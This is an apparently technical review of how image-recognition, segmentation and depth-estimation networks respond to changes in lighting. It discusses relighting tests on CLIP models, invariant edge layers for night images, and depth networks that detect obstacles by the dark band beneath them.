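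In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested four CLIP-type models, which classify a photograph by comparing it with written labels. They used software to relight 300 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, with virtual lamps. They either placed the lamps at random or searched for lighting that would mislead the model.

| Model | Original photographs | Random relighting | Searched relighting |
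|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% |

The search lowered accuracy 9 to 25 points below its level under random relighting, so the average again overstates how well the models do in the worst case. But random relighting alone lowered accuracy by 5 to 26 points, far more than most of the networks tested by Ibrahim and colleagues lost under coloured light. For OpenAI's CLIP, this drop was larger than the additional drop from the search.

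Some of this damage may come from the relighting software. Liu and colleagues used IC-Light, a diffusion model that generates a new version of the picture instead of calculating how light would fall in the scene. *PI-Light* includes examples in which IC-Light changed the colour and gloss of objects, or lit them from the left when asked for light from the right. *PI-Light* describes a competing method, so these examples may not be typical. But OpenAI's GPT-4o also rated Liu and colleagues' pictures as less natural after relighting. On a four-point scale, the average fell from 3.65 for the originals to between 2.24 and 2.56 after random relighting, and to about 2.1 or 2.2 after the search.

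Relighting errors matter more for the searched pictures than for the random ones, because the search keeps whatever makes the model fail, including errors that change the object itself. Some of the drop from 71% to 46% could therefore come from pictures that real lighting would not produce.

Liu and colleagues also showed the relit pictures to six vision-language models, which respond in text to an image and a question. LLaVA-1.6 answered 64% of questions correctly for the original photographs, 50% after random relighting and 43% after the search. For OpenFlamingo, the figures were 45%, 40% and 19%. Relighting affected captions less. The consistency score GPT-4 gave LLaVA-1.6 fell from 72.1 to 69.2 after random relighting and to 61.6 after the search.

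The search targeted only the image-reading part of these models, not their final answers, so a search against the complete model might find even more damaging lights. All six are open models from 2023 and early 2024, and newer systems may do better.

Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be somewhat more robust, since EVA-CLIP is the largest of the four CLIP-type models and lost the least. However, the models also differ in their training. Size alone can't explain why MetaCLIP lost 17 points under random relighting and OpenAI's CLIP lost 26, because both have the same ViT-L/14 design.

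### Is coloured light easy because training imitates it?

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that data augmentation, which randomly alters training images, explains which factors the networks could tolerate. A random colour shift looks much like a change in the colour of the light, and moving an image sideways looks like a change in the object's position. But no simple edit of the pixels can rotate an object in depth or change its size against a fixed background.

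They did not vary the direction of light, but their argument extends to it. Making a single lamp redder multiplies the red, green and blue values by the same three factors everywhere on a matte object, but moving the lamp changes each part of the object differently. Suppose a white box has two visible sides at right angles and is lit by a distant lamp 30 degrees from facing the left side directly. The equation for matte surfaces gives the left side 87% of the maximum brightness and the right side 50%. If the lamp moves to 60 degrees from facing the left side, the two values swap. The left side becomes 42% darker and the right side 73% brighter, which no single adjustment to the whole picture can achieve. The box's cast shadow also moves, creating edges in new places.

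The results of the two most extreme networks fit the idea. SimCLR's training relies on strong random colour distortion, and coloured light raised its accuracy by 1.1 points in linear evaluation and lowered it by 0.7 points after fine-tuning. MAE's standard training crops and flips images but doesn't change their colours, and it lost more accuracy than any other network after fine-tuning. But the two also differ in design and training task, so augmentation may not explain the whole difference.

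The amount of training data is another possible explanation. Four of the networks came in two versions, one trained on ImageNet-1k (1.2 million images) and the other on ImageNet-21k (14 million). In linear evaluation, training on the larger set reduced the loss due to coloured light by about two thirds for all four. The larger set presumably includes more kinds of light, but the training methods for the two versions also sometimes differed.

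The augmentation hypothesis has more difficulty explaining the effect of object size. Standard random crops often enlarge the object, yet changes in size still lower the networks' performance by over 20 points. Ibrahim and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which is that the background stays fixed when the object's size changes, whereas a crop enlarges both. It is uncertain whether this difference accounts for such a large drop.

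Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested augmentation more directly in *OOD-CV-v2* by training the same network with and without it. Their benchmark contains photographs of ten kinds of object, sorted by what makes each one unusual, such as the weather or the object's pose. PixMix, an augmentation method that blends training images with patterned pictures, raised ResNet-50's accuracy in unusual weather from 71.5% to 75.6%, but accuracy in unusual poses stayed at about 76%.

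This is what the hypothesis predicts, but weather is only a rough stand-in for lighting, and accuracy on ordinary photographs also rose by 1.4 points. The pattern is less clear in object detection, where a network must locate objects as well as classify them. PixMix raised the detection score for unusual weather by 6.4 points, but it also raised the scores for unusual poses by 2.0 points and unusual shapes by 2.5.

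Colour augmentation therefore plausibly explains part of the networks' tolerance of coloured light, and it gives good reason to expect that they tolerate moved lamps less well. Zhu and colleagues' finding that brightness and colour adjustments give little of the benefit of physically simulated light also supports this. A stricter test would be to train copies of one network with and without colour augmentation, then measure their losses separately under coloured lamps and moved lamps. If the hypothesis is right, colour augmentation should help much more with coloured lamps.

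### Convolutional networks and transformers

On Madan and colleagues' rendered pictures, all three transformers were less accurate than the convolutional networks, and the search made more of their correct answers wrong. These two results may have the same cause, because a network that is often wrong is probably also close to being wrong on many of the pictures it gets right. Across the seven networks, those that were more accurate on familiar objects tended to have a smaller share of their correct answers made wrong by the search (rank correlation −0.86).

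The transformers may also have had too little training data. Madan and colleagues list a pretrained version only for ResNet-18, so the transformers probably started from random weights. Transformers usually need more training data than convolutional networks. DeiT, a transformer designed to learn from less data, was more accurate than the ordinary ViT, and fewer of its correct answers became wrong under the search. In the 2022 tests on rendered rooms, where the transformer and ResNet-18 were both pretrained on ImageNet, the transformer did better under unseen lighting.

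Other comparisons also do not show a general weakness in transformers. In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, the ordinary vision transformer lost slightly less to coloured light than ResNet-50 in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. But MAE, also a transformer, lost by far the most after fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with Swin-T, a transformer of similar size, and found that unusual photographs lowered the accuracy of both by about the same amount.

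CLIP allows a fairer comparison, because OpenAI released both transformer and ResNet versions trained on the same data. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied nine kinds of edit to photographs, including changes in brightness and contrast. The transformers' features changed less than those of ResNets of similar size, for every edit in all three collections of photographs. But these edits only altered pixels, so the results don't show which version would be more robust to a moving lamp. Taken together, the results give no reason to prefer either design for lighting in general, and how a network was trained seems to matter more.

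### Brightness edits and stable features

In *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023) changed the brightness of photographs to test older convolutional networks. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 80.0% when they halved the pixel values and to 71.6% when they doubled them. Training with AugMix, an augmentation method, reduced these drops. Despite the paper's title, the edit multiplies every pixel by the same number and moves no shadows. Doubling also pushes many pixels past the maximum value, where the software cuts them off, so part of the larger drop in accuracy probably comes from lost detail.

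Brightness changes reduced accuracy much less in the 2026 measurements by Liu and colleagues. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.4% to 66.3% for a CLIP classifier and from 86.6% to 85.7% for a linear classifier on DINOv2 features. On photographs of food, the losses were 3.6 and 3.3 points. The edits differed in strength from those of 2023, so the smaller losses don't necessarily mean that newer networks are more robust. The reported losses are also averages over several settings of each edit.

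To measure how much the features themselves change, Liu and colleagues calculated the radius of the smallest ball that contains the features of all edited versions of an image. The radius is 0 if the features never change and can be at most 1. A single version with very different features makes the ball larger, so this is a worst-case measure, although it covers only five settings of each edit. Average accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the radius grew, so for these edits, at least, stable features went with stable answers.

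DINOv2's features were more stable than those of a CLIP transformer of the same size when brightness or contrast changed, but less stable under some kinds of blur. The larger DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one, while the larger CLIP models were generally less stable than the smaller ones. This is further reason to doubt that EVA-CLIP withstood relighting better simply because it was larger.

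There is much less evidence about how features respond to a real change of light direction. In *PI-Light*'s four-image comparison, the similarities correspond to rotations of DINOv2's features by about 12 and 14 degrees when the light changed, and about 26 degrees when image quality dropped. Changing the light therefore had about half the effect of reducing image quality, a larger effect than a similarity of 0.97 suggests.

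The purpose of the comparison may also have made the figures look better. *PI-Light* trains a relighting model with a penalty for changes in DINOv2's features between the original and relit pictures. It takes these features from the last hidden layer because that layer worked best for this purpose, so other layers may be less stable. The degraded picture came from running a relighting model at an unsuitable setting. If the other relit pictures came from the model trained with the penalty, the penalty partly explains their similarity.

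Meta has since released DINOv3, and the figures for DINOv2 may not apply to it. Photographs of the same scenes under many real lamps would give a more reliable estimate for either network. They would also show how much the features change under the worst lamp, which two pairs of pictures cannot show.

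## Recognition at night by models trained on daylight

When Hu and colleagues halved the brightness of photographs, ResNet-50 lost about six percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy falls much further on photographs taken at night. Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, trained a ResNet-18 on daytime photographs of ten kinds of object. It recognised 80% of new daytime photographs but only 48% of night ones. They then added a layer that removes some of the effects of lighting before the network receives the image. Zhu and colleagues instead trained a network to represent the lighting.

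### Why night is more than a darker day

A camera sensor counts photons, which arrive at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count typically varies by about √N. That is an error of 1% for 10,000 photons in daylight and 10% for 100 photons at night. Brightening the picture afterwards multiplies the error along with the signal. *PixIE* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a network for restoring dark photographs, lists distorted colours and lost texture as further problems. In a severely underexposed picture, noise and texture become hard to tell apart.

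Lin and colleagues also measured how noise and low brightness separately affect DINOv3's features. To isolate noise, they compared a clean photograph with a dark one brightened to match it. To isolate low brightness, they compared the brightened version with the original dark one. In both comparisons the features became more similar in deeper layers, so the network partly compensates for both problems, but early layers receive a badly altered signal.

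Light is also distributed differently at night, because each lamp lights a small area, while the sun and sky light a whole street. A surface 20 metres from a bare bulb gets a sixteenth of the light that reaches one at 5 metres. The same pavement can be too bright for the sensor under a lamp and nearly black between two lamps, and no processing can recover detail the camera didn't record. The lamps also differ in colour, from orange street lights to red tail lights, so no single colour correction suits the whole picture.

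A car's headlights cast a pedestrian's shadow along the road, away from the car, and the shadow changes length and direction as the car approaches. An oncoming car casts a second shadow of the same person in the opposite direction. Daytime street photographs, lit by one sun high above the scene, don't contain shadows like these.

### Cancelling the strength of the light

The layer that Lengyel and colleagues built, called CIConv, computes edges that certain changes of light should not affect. They start from this model of reflected light:

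E = e × ((1 − ρ)² R + ρ)

Here E is the light of one wavelength that reaches the camera from a point, e is the light of that wavelength that falls on the point, and R is the material's reflectance. A fraction ρ of the incoming light bounces straight off a glossy surface without picking up the material's colour. For a matte surface ρ is 0, so E = e × R.

The most successful of their invariants, W, divides each change in the image by the local brightness. Write E_x for the change in E over a small step to the right, and R_x for the change in reflectance. If the same amount of light falls on both points, then

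E_x / E = (e × R_x) / (e × R) = R_x / R

and the strength of the light cancels. Suppose paint of reflectance 0.6 borders on paint of 0.3. Under 100 units of light the camera receives 60 and 30, and under one unit it receives 0.6 and 0.3. The difference shrinks a hundredfold, but the difference divided by the average is 0.67 both times.

W does not cancel shadow edges. Where the light also changes between the two points, the ratio becomes R_x / R + e_x / e, and the second term makes the border of a shadow look like a change in the surface itself.

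A second invariant, C, removes this term by comparing colours. It divides a measure of colour (how the light from a point varies with wavelength) by the brightness at that point, then looks for changes across the image. The division cancels the strength of the light at each point, so differences in strength between points have no effect. A shadow edge disappears if the light has the same colour on both sides. Unfortunately, the border between light grey and dark grey paint also disappears, because neither has any colour to compare.

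The table shows which effects each of the five variants discounts.

| Variant | Shadow and shading edges | Strength of the light | Colour of the light | Highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | no | no | no | no |
| W | no | yes | no | no |
| C | yes | yes | no | no |
| N | yes | yes | yes | no |
| H | yes | yes | no | yes |

E is an ordinary edge detector, included for comparison. N extends C to cancel the colour of the light as well, if that colour is the same at neighbouring points. H compares only hues. Under white light, a highlight adds the same amount at every wavelength, so it does not affect the differences between wavelengths.

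A camera records three colour channels, not a full spectrum, so the layer estimates brightness and two colour measures from weighted sums of red, green and blue. It then blurs them slightly before detecting edges. The width of the blur, σ, sets the scale of the edges, and a larger σ removes more noise but also more fine detail. Lengyel and colleagues learn σ along with the network's other weights. They write it as σ = 2^s and train s, which keeps σ positive and makes training more stable. Finally, the layer takes the logarithm of the squared edge strength and rescales each image to a standard average and spread. The rest of the network receives this single edge map instead of the colour image.

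When they fixed σ at various values instead, a poor choice clearly lowered accuracy. The learned value matched the best one for daytime photographs, which was also the best at night. That was partly luck, because training on daytime photographs does little to make a model robust to noise, and a noisier camera might need a wider blur.

### From rendered lamps to real nights

Lengyel and colleagues first tested the layer on rendered objects. They trained ResNet-18 on 1,000 images of each of ten classes, all under light with a colour temperature of 6,500 kelvin, roughly that of daylight. The test set had 300 images per class for each lighting condition, which included weaker and stronger light and colours from orange (1,900 kelvin) to blue (20,000 kelvin). The ordinary network's accuracy dropped quickly as the lighting became less like that in training. The networks with invariant layers were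 more stable, and W performed best throughout, although it is not invariant to the colour of the light.

The ordinary network was at a disadvantage in this test because its training included random flips, crops and rotations but no random changes of brightness or colour. For the test on real photographs, Lengyel and colleagues added such changes to the training. They assembled a collection called CODaN, with 10,000 daytime photographs for training and separate test sets of 3,000 daytime and 3,000 nighttime photographs. The figures are averages over three runs.

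| Network | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without colour augmentation | 79.0% | 36.0% |
| Ordinary | 80.4% | 48.3% |
| Ordinary, greyscale input | 80.7% | 51.4% |
| Ordinary, statistics recalculated at night | 79.7% | 55.6% |
| W layer, without colour augmentation | 79.7% | 53.6% |
| W layer | 81.5% | 59.7% |

The W layer raised night accuracy by 11 points and closed about a third of the gap between day and night. The other four variants scored between 50% and 53% at night. One of them, E, also turns the picture into edges but does not divide out the brightness, so most of W's gain must come from that division.

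Without colour augmentation, adding the W layer raised performance by almost 18 points. Random changes of brightness and colour alone improved the ordinary network by 12 points, so the benefits of the two methods partly overlap. This fits the suggestion by Ibrahim and colleagues that augmentation accounts for much of networks' tolerance to simple lighting changes.

A method that uses no physics came fairly close to matching W. It recalculates the averages used in batch normalisation from each batch of test photographs, so the network adjusts to the night images as it classifies them. But it needs large batches in which all the classes are about equally common, which a camera on a moving car would not provide.

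CODaN combines pictures from ImageNet, COCO and ExDark, a collection of low-light photographs. The night pictures therefore probably differ from the daytime ones in composition and camera as well as light, and these other differences may cause some of the remaining 22-point gap.

The layer also helped with street scenes at night. Lengyel and colleagues trained a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road or person, on the 2,975 daytime training pictures of Cityscapes. The usual score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the area where the prediction and the truth overlap divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the classes. W raised mIoU from 34.1 to 41.6 on the 50 pictures of Nighttime Driving and from 30.6 to 34.5 on the test set of Dark Zurich. The best method that also trained on night pictures reached 49.4 and 42.5 on the same two sets. In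 place recognition, which matches a photograph to others of the same location, W raised a ResNet-101's score on Tokyo 24/7 from 85.0 to 88.3.

These gains are perhaps surprising, since the derivation assumes matte, opaque surfaces and one uniform light source, and a night street has neither. But W only compares neighbouring points, and the light from a street lamp fades gradually enough to be nearly equal at both. The assumption of uniform light still fails at shadow edges and at the lamps themselves.

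Discarding colour also removes information that can help to identify a traffic light or a ripe tomato. But when Lengyel and colleagues gave the network both the invariant edges and the colour picture, accuracy fell. They leave combining the two to future work.

*On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* (Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) also added fixed filters, modelled on cells in the retina, which subtract the brightness around a point from the brightness at its centre. The filters raised accuracy from 40.8% to 44.4% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with unchanged lighting. Such a filter does not respond to evenly lit areas, but its response to an edge still grows and shrinks with the light because, unlike W, it does not divide by brightness.

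Another approach is to brighten the picture first and leave the recognition network unchanged. Lin and colleagues compared ten enhancement methods by how well a detector then found objects in ExDark. Average precision ranged from 64.9% to 72.8%, with their own method highest. More accurate restoration did not always lead to better detection. The detector reached 70.1% with EnlightenGAN but only 67.8% with DiffLL, even though DiffLL restored test photographs far more accurately, almost matching Lin and colleagues' method.

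### Training a network to represent the light

CIConv removes information about the light, but Zhu and colleagues train a network to keep some of it. A virtual agent walked through rendered houses and stopped at 102,197 viewpoints. At each one, the software produced ten images, one under default lighting and nine lit by different realistic surroundings.

The network is a ResNet-50 with two small output networks, or heads, on top. The content head learns to give similar features to images from nearly the same viewpoint. Its penalty for one image is

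content loss = −average of log [ exp(s_match / τ) / sum of exp(s / τ) ]

where s is the cosine similarity between the image's features and those of another image, and τ is a constant set to 0.2. The average runs over all images that match in viewpoint, and the sum over a store of 4,096 images for comparison. Suppose one match has a similarity of 0.9 and 100 other images have 0.1. The fraction is then 0.35 and the loss 1.0. If the similarity of the match falls to 0.5, the loss rises to 2.7.

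The lighting head uses the same formula, but here two images match if they share the same lighting, whatever they show. A kitchen at dusk should resemble the same kitchen at noon for the content head, and a bedroom at dusk for the lighting head. The total loss is

total = content loss + α × lighting loss

with α = 1 in the main experiments. Both losses adjust the shared ResNet-50, and the lighting head gets one eighth of the final features.

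Zhu and colleagues tested the result by training linear probes on the ResNet-50's features. For object detection on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection with 20 classes, they fine-tuned the network instead. The comparison network was trained on the same rendered images but had only a content head. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard errors.

| Test | Content head only | Two heads, all features | Two heads, content features |
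|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, objects | 20.2 ± 0.1 | 21.7 ± 0.4 | 20.6 ± 0.6 |
| ExDark, objects | 28.7 ± 0.4 | 28.9 ± 0.2 | 29.9 ± 0.1 |
| ExDark, type of lighting | 50.1 ± 0.4 | 52.8 ± 0.2 | 52.1 ± 0.3 |
| PASCAL VOC, detection | 48.6 ± 0.1 | 48.9 ± 0.2 | not reported |

The improvement varies considerably in size, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as consistent. The gains of 1.5 points on ImageNet and 2.7 points in naming the lighting are much larger than the spread between runs, but the gain of 0.3 points on PASCAL VOC is hardly larger than its uncertainty. The full set of features produced no measurable gain for objects in low light, where one would most expect a benefit.

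The content features alone scored 1.2 points higher than the comparison network on those objects, and adding the lighting features to them lowered object accuracy by a point. These results fit poorly with the claim by Zhu and colleagues that the lighting features contribute substantially on ExDark.

All the ImageNet scores are very low by current standards, because the network learned from rendered houses. A larger network trained on real photographs might gain less or nothing. But the idea also applies beyond contrastive training on rendered light. When Zhu and colleagues trained a network to name both the object and the change in labelled ImageNet photographs with artificially altered brightness and colour, object accuracy rose from 42.3% to 43.5%.

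### Whether to discard the light or represent it

The best argument for discarding information about the light is that it can work far outside the training conditions. The formula for W gives an edge the same value under a lamp of any strength, so the network doesn't need night photographs to learn this. A network that has learned to represent ten rendered lights may misjudge an eleventh. Removing the information also prevents the network from using it as a shortcut, as a network could with Sakai and colleagues' grid.

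However, a fixed filter has to process each edge before anything is known about the scene. W keeps both the edge of a hard shadow on a grey wall and the edge between two grey paints, while C loses both. A network that also represents the light can keep both edges and work out later which is a shadow and which is a change of paint, as Flachot and colleagues' lightness network did with the shadows on the floor.

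C, N and H discount more of the lighting than W and did worse at night, which partly supports this argument. But Lengyel and colleagues point out that these variants also seem to amplify noise in dark areas, so the loss of grey edges may not be the whole explanation.

Zhu and colleagues' results are weak evidence that models represent the light. The content features that worked best for recognizing objects in ExDark were also better than the comparison network's features for identifying the type of lighting, so better recognition went along with more information about the light. But the classifiers in that test learned from dark photographs in ExDark, so the test shows little about a network whose labeled training images were all taken in daylight.

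Neither experiment compares the two approaches with each other. Lengyel and colleagues compare discarding lighting information with ordinary training, while Zhu and colleagues add a lighting objective to a network that already learns to match scenes across different lights. A direct test would train four versions of one network on the same daylight photographs and test them all at night: one with a W layer, one with a lighting head, one with both and one with neither. The version with both is worth including because a network could discard the overall strength of the light, which carries little information about objects, and still represent its direction and colour.

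### Night driving with large pretrained networks

Results on ACDC, a collection of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, show how much recent networks have improved. Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, combined frozen CLIP and DINOv2 models with other parts trained only on Cityscapes. Their system, SIFR, scored 57.9 mIoU at night. The table compares it with other systems whose only labels came from Cityscapes. The last four systems build on large pretrained models such as DINOv2. The averages cover the scores for fog, rain and snow. The figures for Causal-Tune come from *Causal-Tune* (2025), and the rest from Bai and colleagues.

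| System | Night | Fog, rain and snow (average) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustNet (ResNet) | 24.3 | 56.7 | 32.4 |
| CMFormer (transformer) | 33.7 | 69.9 | 36.2 |
| HGFormer (transformer) | 52.7 | 70.2 | 17.5 |
| Rein | 55.9 | 74.2 | 18.3 |
| FADA | 57.4 | 76.2 | 18.8 |
| Causal-Tune | 56.2 | 77.3 | 21.1 |
| SIFR | 57.9 | 77.7 | 19.8 |

Night scores have more than doubled since RobustNet in 2021. But the gap between night and bad-weather scores has stayed at about 20 points across the last five systems, so recent progress has not been specific to darkness. SIFR also scored 78.5 on Mapillary, a collection of street photographs from around the world, mostly taken by day. It would presumably score even higher on new pictures from Cityscapes itself, which would make its full drop from day to night more than 20 points.

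Large-scale pretraining probably helped, but HGFormer came within about three points of Rein without it. CLIP and DINOv2 learned from enormous collections that must include many night photographs, so for systems built on them, only the labelled street scenes were limited to daylight.

In one experiment, *Causal-Tune* removed the slowly varying part of DINOv2's features, where smooth differences in lighting would mostly appear. The night score rose from 55.9 to 57.3, but the fog score fell from 79.5 to 73.2. Removing only the rapidly varying part had the opposite effect, with scores of 54.8 at night and 80.5 in fog. The information a network can safely discard evidently depends on the conditions it will face. The 1.4-point gain at night also closes little of the gap with daylight performance.

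On Dark Zurich the scores can be much lower. *PEPR* (2026) trained SegFormer, a widely used transformer, on Cityscapes and obtained 19.6 on the night validation pictures. The paper's own method, which also learns from a sensor that registers changes in brightness, reached 20.3. Lengyel and colleagues used the test pictures, so their figures are not comparable with these. RefineNet, the network they started from, scored 30.6 on the test pictures but only 15.2 on the validation pictures.

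Unlabelled night photographs help far more than any of the built-in remedies. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports 52.8 on the same validation pictures for a system that adapted to Dark Zurich's night scenes during training, though that system also started from a stronger network than *PEPR* did. Adapting during use is less reliable. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) reports that a larger SegFormer scored 40.3 on ACDC at night without adaptation and 45.5 with the best method. Recalculating the batch statistics, which had helped on CODaN, lowered its score to 38.2.

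Published tests do not establish how well DINOv3 segments night scenes when trained only on daylight labels. *DINOv3* (2025) evaluates segmentation on four standard datasets, none of them devoted to night scenes. *ICM* (2026) applies DINOv3 to ACDC, but its method adapts to images of the adverse conditions, so its results do not show what daylight labels alone can achieve.

When a vehicle's recognition system is trained by day, adding a camera to its other sensors can make it perform worse at night. *UP-Fuse* (2026) retrained several systems on 630 daytime driving scenes and tested them on 15 night scenes. Three earlier systems that combine a camera with lidar, which measures distance with its own laser light, scored 2.1 to 3.1 points lower than their lidar-only versions. They had learned to rely on the camera in daylight and kept using its features at night, when the images were too dark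 to be informative. *UP-Fuse*'s own system estimates how reliable the camera's features are in each region, and it scored only 0.1 points above its lidar-only version.

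## Depth networks that find obstacles by the shadow beneath them

A system with only a single camera cannot measure the distance to an obstacle directly, as lidar does, so it needs a network to estimate the distance at every pixel, a task known as monocular depth estimation. In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) edited road pictures and recorded how the estimated distances changed, to find out what evidence such networks use. One network missed a fridge on the road until they added a black shadow under it.

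"How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?" tested four networks trained on KITTI, a collection of driving scenes recorded from a car: MonoDepth, SfMLearner, Semodepth and LKVOLearner. The tests with shadows and dark edges used only MonoDepth, which learned depth from pairs of pictures taken side by side.

### Distance from height in the picture

A network could work out how far away a car is from its size in the picture. If the car is H metres tall and covers h pixels from top to bottom, then

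distance = f × H / h

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. It could also use the point where the car meets the road. If the camera is Y metres above a flat road and the contact point is y pixels below the horizon, then

distance = f × Y / y

If f is 700 pixels and the camera is 1.6 metres up, a car that meets the road 70 pixels below the horizon is 16 metres away, and one that meets it 35 pixels below is 32 metres away. The first formula requires the object's height, while the second works for any object on flat ground as long as the network can find the contact point.

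To separate the effects of an object's vertical position and its size, van Dijk and de Croon cut out objects, mostly cars, and pasted them into free spaces in other KITTI pictures. They simulated distances up to three times the original. In the control pictures, the object both shrank and moved up towards the horizon, as it would in reality. In one of the other two sets it only moved, and in the other it only shrank.

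When the object moved vertically but stayed the same size, all four networks still roughly tracked the intended distance, though with some bias, and MonoDepth's estimates varied more than in the control pictures. When the object shrank without moving, no network detected a change in distance. The networks therefore relied mainly on vertical position, although the small errors in the first case suggest size had some influence.

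### Tilting the camera

The second formula measures position from the horizon, which moves in the picture when the camera tilts. A network can either find the horizon in each picture or assume it stays in its usual place. In unedited KITTI pictures, where the horizon moves by about 10 pixels either way, a one-pixel shift in the true horizon moved the horizon in MonoDepth's depth map by an average of 0.60 pixels. Errors in measuring the true horizon could have lowered this figure, so van Dijk and de Croon also cropped each picture at different heights to imitate a tilt of two to three degrees. Their 2019 preprint gives a figure of 0.71 for this test. The other three networks also underestimated the shift.

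With a figure of 0.71, a horizon shift of 30 pixels leaves about 9 pixels uncorrected. If the network otherwise followed the formula, it would estimate that the car that is 16 metres away is at about 14 or 18 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. Cropping changed the estimated distances to obstacles, even though it leaves the gap between a car and the horizon unchanged. This suggests that the networks relied more on an object's position in the frame than on its distance from the horizon. They also underestimated sideways tilts of the camera.

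### The missing fridge

MonoDepth did not reliably detect a fridge and a dog that van Dijk and de Croon pasted onto the road, neither of which appears in the training pictures. In the example they show, its depth map has flat road where the objects stand. A network that needs only the contact point should be able to locate any object that stands on the road, including these.

Colour did not explain the difference between these objects and cars. MonoDepth's average error was 12.4% of the true distance on normal pictures and 13.0% on greyscale ones. It rose to 24.4% when every object was filled with the average colour of its class, which removed the texture. The error was lower, at 19.2%, with unrealistic flat colours, perhaps because these made neighbouring regions easier to tell apart.

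MonoDepth did not need familiar shapes either. It detected triangles pasted onto the road, and its estimates of their distance seemed to depend on their lowest points. It still detected a car after van Dijk and de Croon removed everything inside the outline. Without the bottom edge, however, the depth map showed the sides of the car as two thin, separate objects.

They then varied the brightness and thickness of the bottom edge in 60 road pictures, and compared the estimated distances with MonoDepth's own estimate for a realistic object. With a completely black edge at least 13 pixels thick, the distances differed by less than 10% on average. A black edge worked better than one with realistic texture. A white edge did not lead to a successful detection, although it contrasted with the road about as strongly. TU Delft's *How deep neural networks see distances in a single image*, a summary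 of the research for a general audience, says that networks can miss objects that contrast too little with the road, but the white edge shows that contrast alone is not enough, at least for MonoDepth.

Van Dijk and de Croon also added a black shadow under the fridge and the dog, and MonoDepth then detected both. It detected the fridge only up to the line between its doors, presumably because it took that line for the top edge. This test has only two objects and no error figures, so the measurements with the bottom edge are stronger evidence that MonoDepth relies on a dark band.

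### Why the cue works in training

Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark region beneath it. The car's underside is close to the road and blocks direct sunlight and most of the light from the sky, so the region is dark even on cloudy days and looks much the same under a white car as under a black one. It is also close to where the tyres meet the road, so its height in the image gives the car's distance.

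MonoDepth learned to use shadows without being taught what a shadow is. It was trained to estimate depth accurately, and detecting dark horizontal bands would have improved its estimates for almost every car. Van Dijk and de Croon leave open how much of the networks' behavior comes from the lack of variety in KITTI and how much comes from the design of convolutional networks.

### Where it can fail

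The fridge and the dog show that the cue can fail with unfamiliar objects, but not how often it would fail on a real road. A real fridge would darken the ground around it somewhat, but the pasted one left the road unchanged, so the edited picture is physically impossible, as were the rooms from which Flachot and colleagues removed the floor shadows.

Neither version of the paper tests diffuse light, but the geometry suggests that it would affect some objects more than others. Under an even grey sky, the road beneath a car is still dark because the car hides nearly all of the sky. A fridge standing flat on the road has no gap beneath it. It can hide at most about half the sky from the road beside it, so the road there still receives at least half its usual light. The fridge's shadow is therefore faint, whereas MonoDepth responds best to a thick black band.

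Strong sunlight could cause a different error by moving the band away from the contact point. If the sun is behind a car 16 metres away, its shadow might extend two metres towards the camera. The near edge of the shadow would then be 80 pixels below the horizon instead of 70, and a network that mistook this edge for the contact point would estimate a distance of 14 metres.

Neither version of the paper tests a shadow without an object. The closest test uses one of the triangles, which the preprint describes as uniformly black, and MonoDepth treated it as an obstacle. But a sharp black triangle looks unlike most shadows on a road, and training images of sunlit streets must have included many shadows of trees and buildings on the ground. Measuring how often a network mistakes such shadows for obstacles would require real shadows or realistic copies.

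### Is it a shortcut?

People also use cast shadows, among other cues, to infer depth from a still view (*Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, 2025). In *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, Mortimer and Wünsche (2023) quote an explanation by Brenner and Smeets, who study human vision, that a shadow close to an object suggests the object is near the surface, while a wide gap between them suggests the object is further from the surface.

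A dark region under an object has a physical cause that also exists outside the training data, so it is sound evidence, unlike the grain in ray-traced pictures, which is a poor guide to the light in photographs. A network that discarded all shadows, as some methods for coping with new lighting try to do, would lose useful information about distance.

MonoDepth's use of the cue is still a shortcut, because the network depends on it so heavily. A person would use the shadow to judge whether the fridge touches the road, but would see the fridge without it. The dark band helped MonoDepth detect the obstacle in the first place. A plain black strip also helped, so the network may have learned to associate darkness at the bottom of a shape with an obstacle without representing the band as a shadow.

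Another useful test would be to lift an object in the picture and leave its shadow on the road. A person could tell from the gap between the object and its shadow that the object was floating, but a network that used only the object's lowest point would place it further away.

### Do later depth models still need the shadow?

Mortimer and Wünsche repeated several of the tests on DPT, a depth network that combines a ResNet-50 with a transformer. DPT detected the fridge without the added shadow, and adding it brought no noticeable improvement. When they retested MonoDepth, it detected part of the fridge's lower half even without the shadow, and more of it with the shadow.

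DPT also followed camera tilt better than MonoDepth, but it still used the contact point. Their blog post of the same title says that the size of known objects also contributed to DPT's estimates, whereas the slides say that size was not a cue. DPT had trained on a varied mixture of depth datasets before its final training on KITTI, so either the broader training or the new design could explain why it did not need the shadow.

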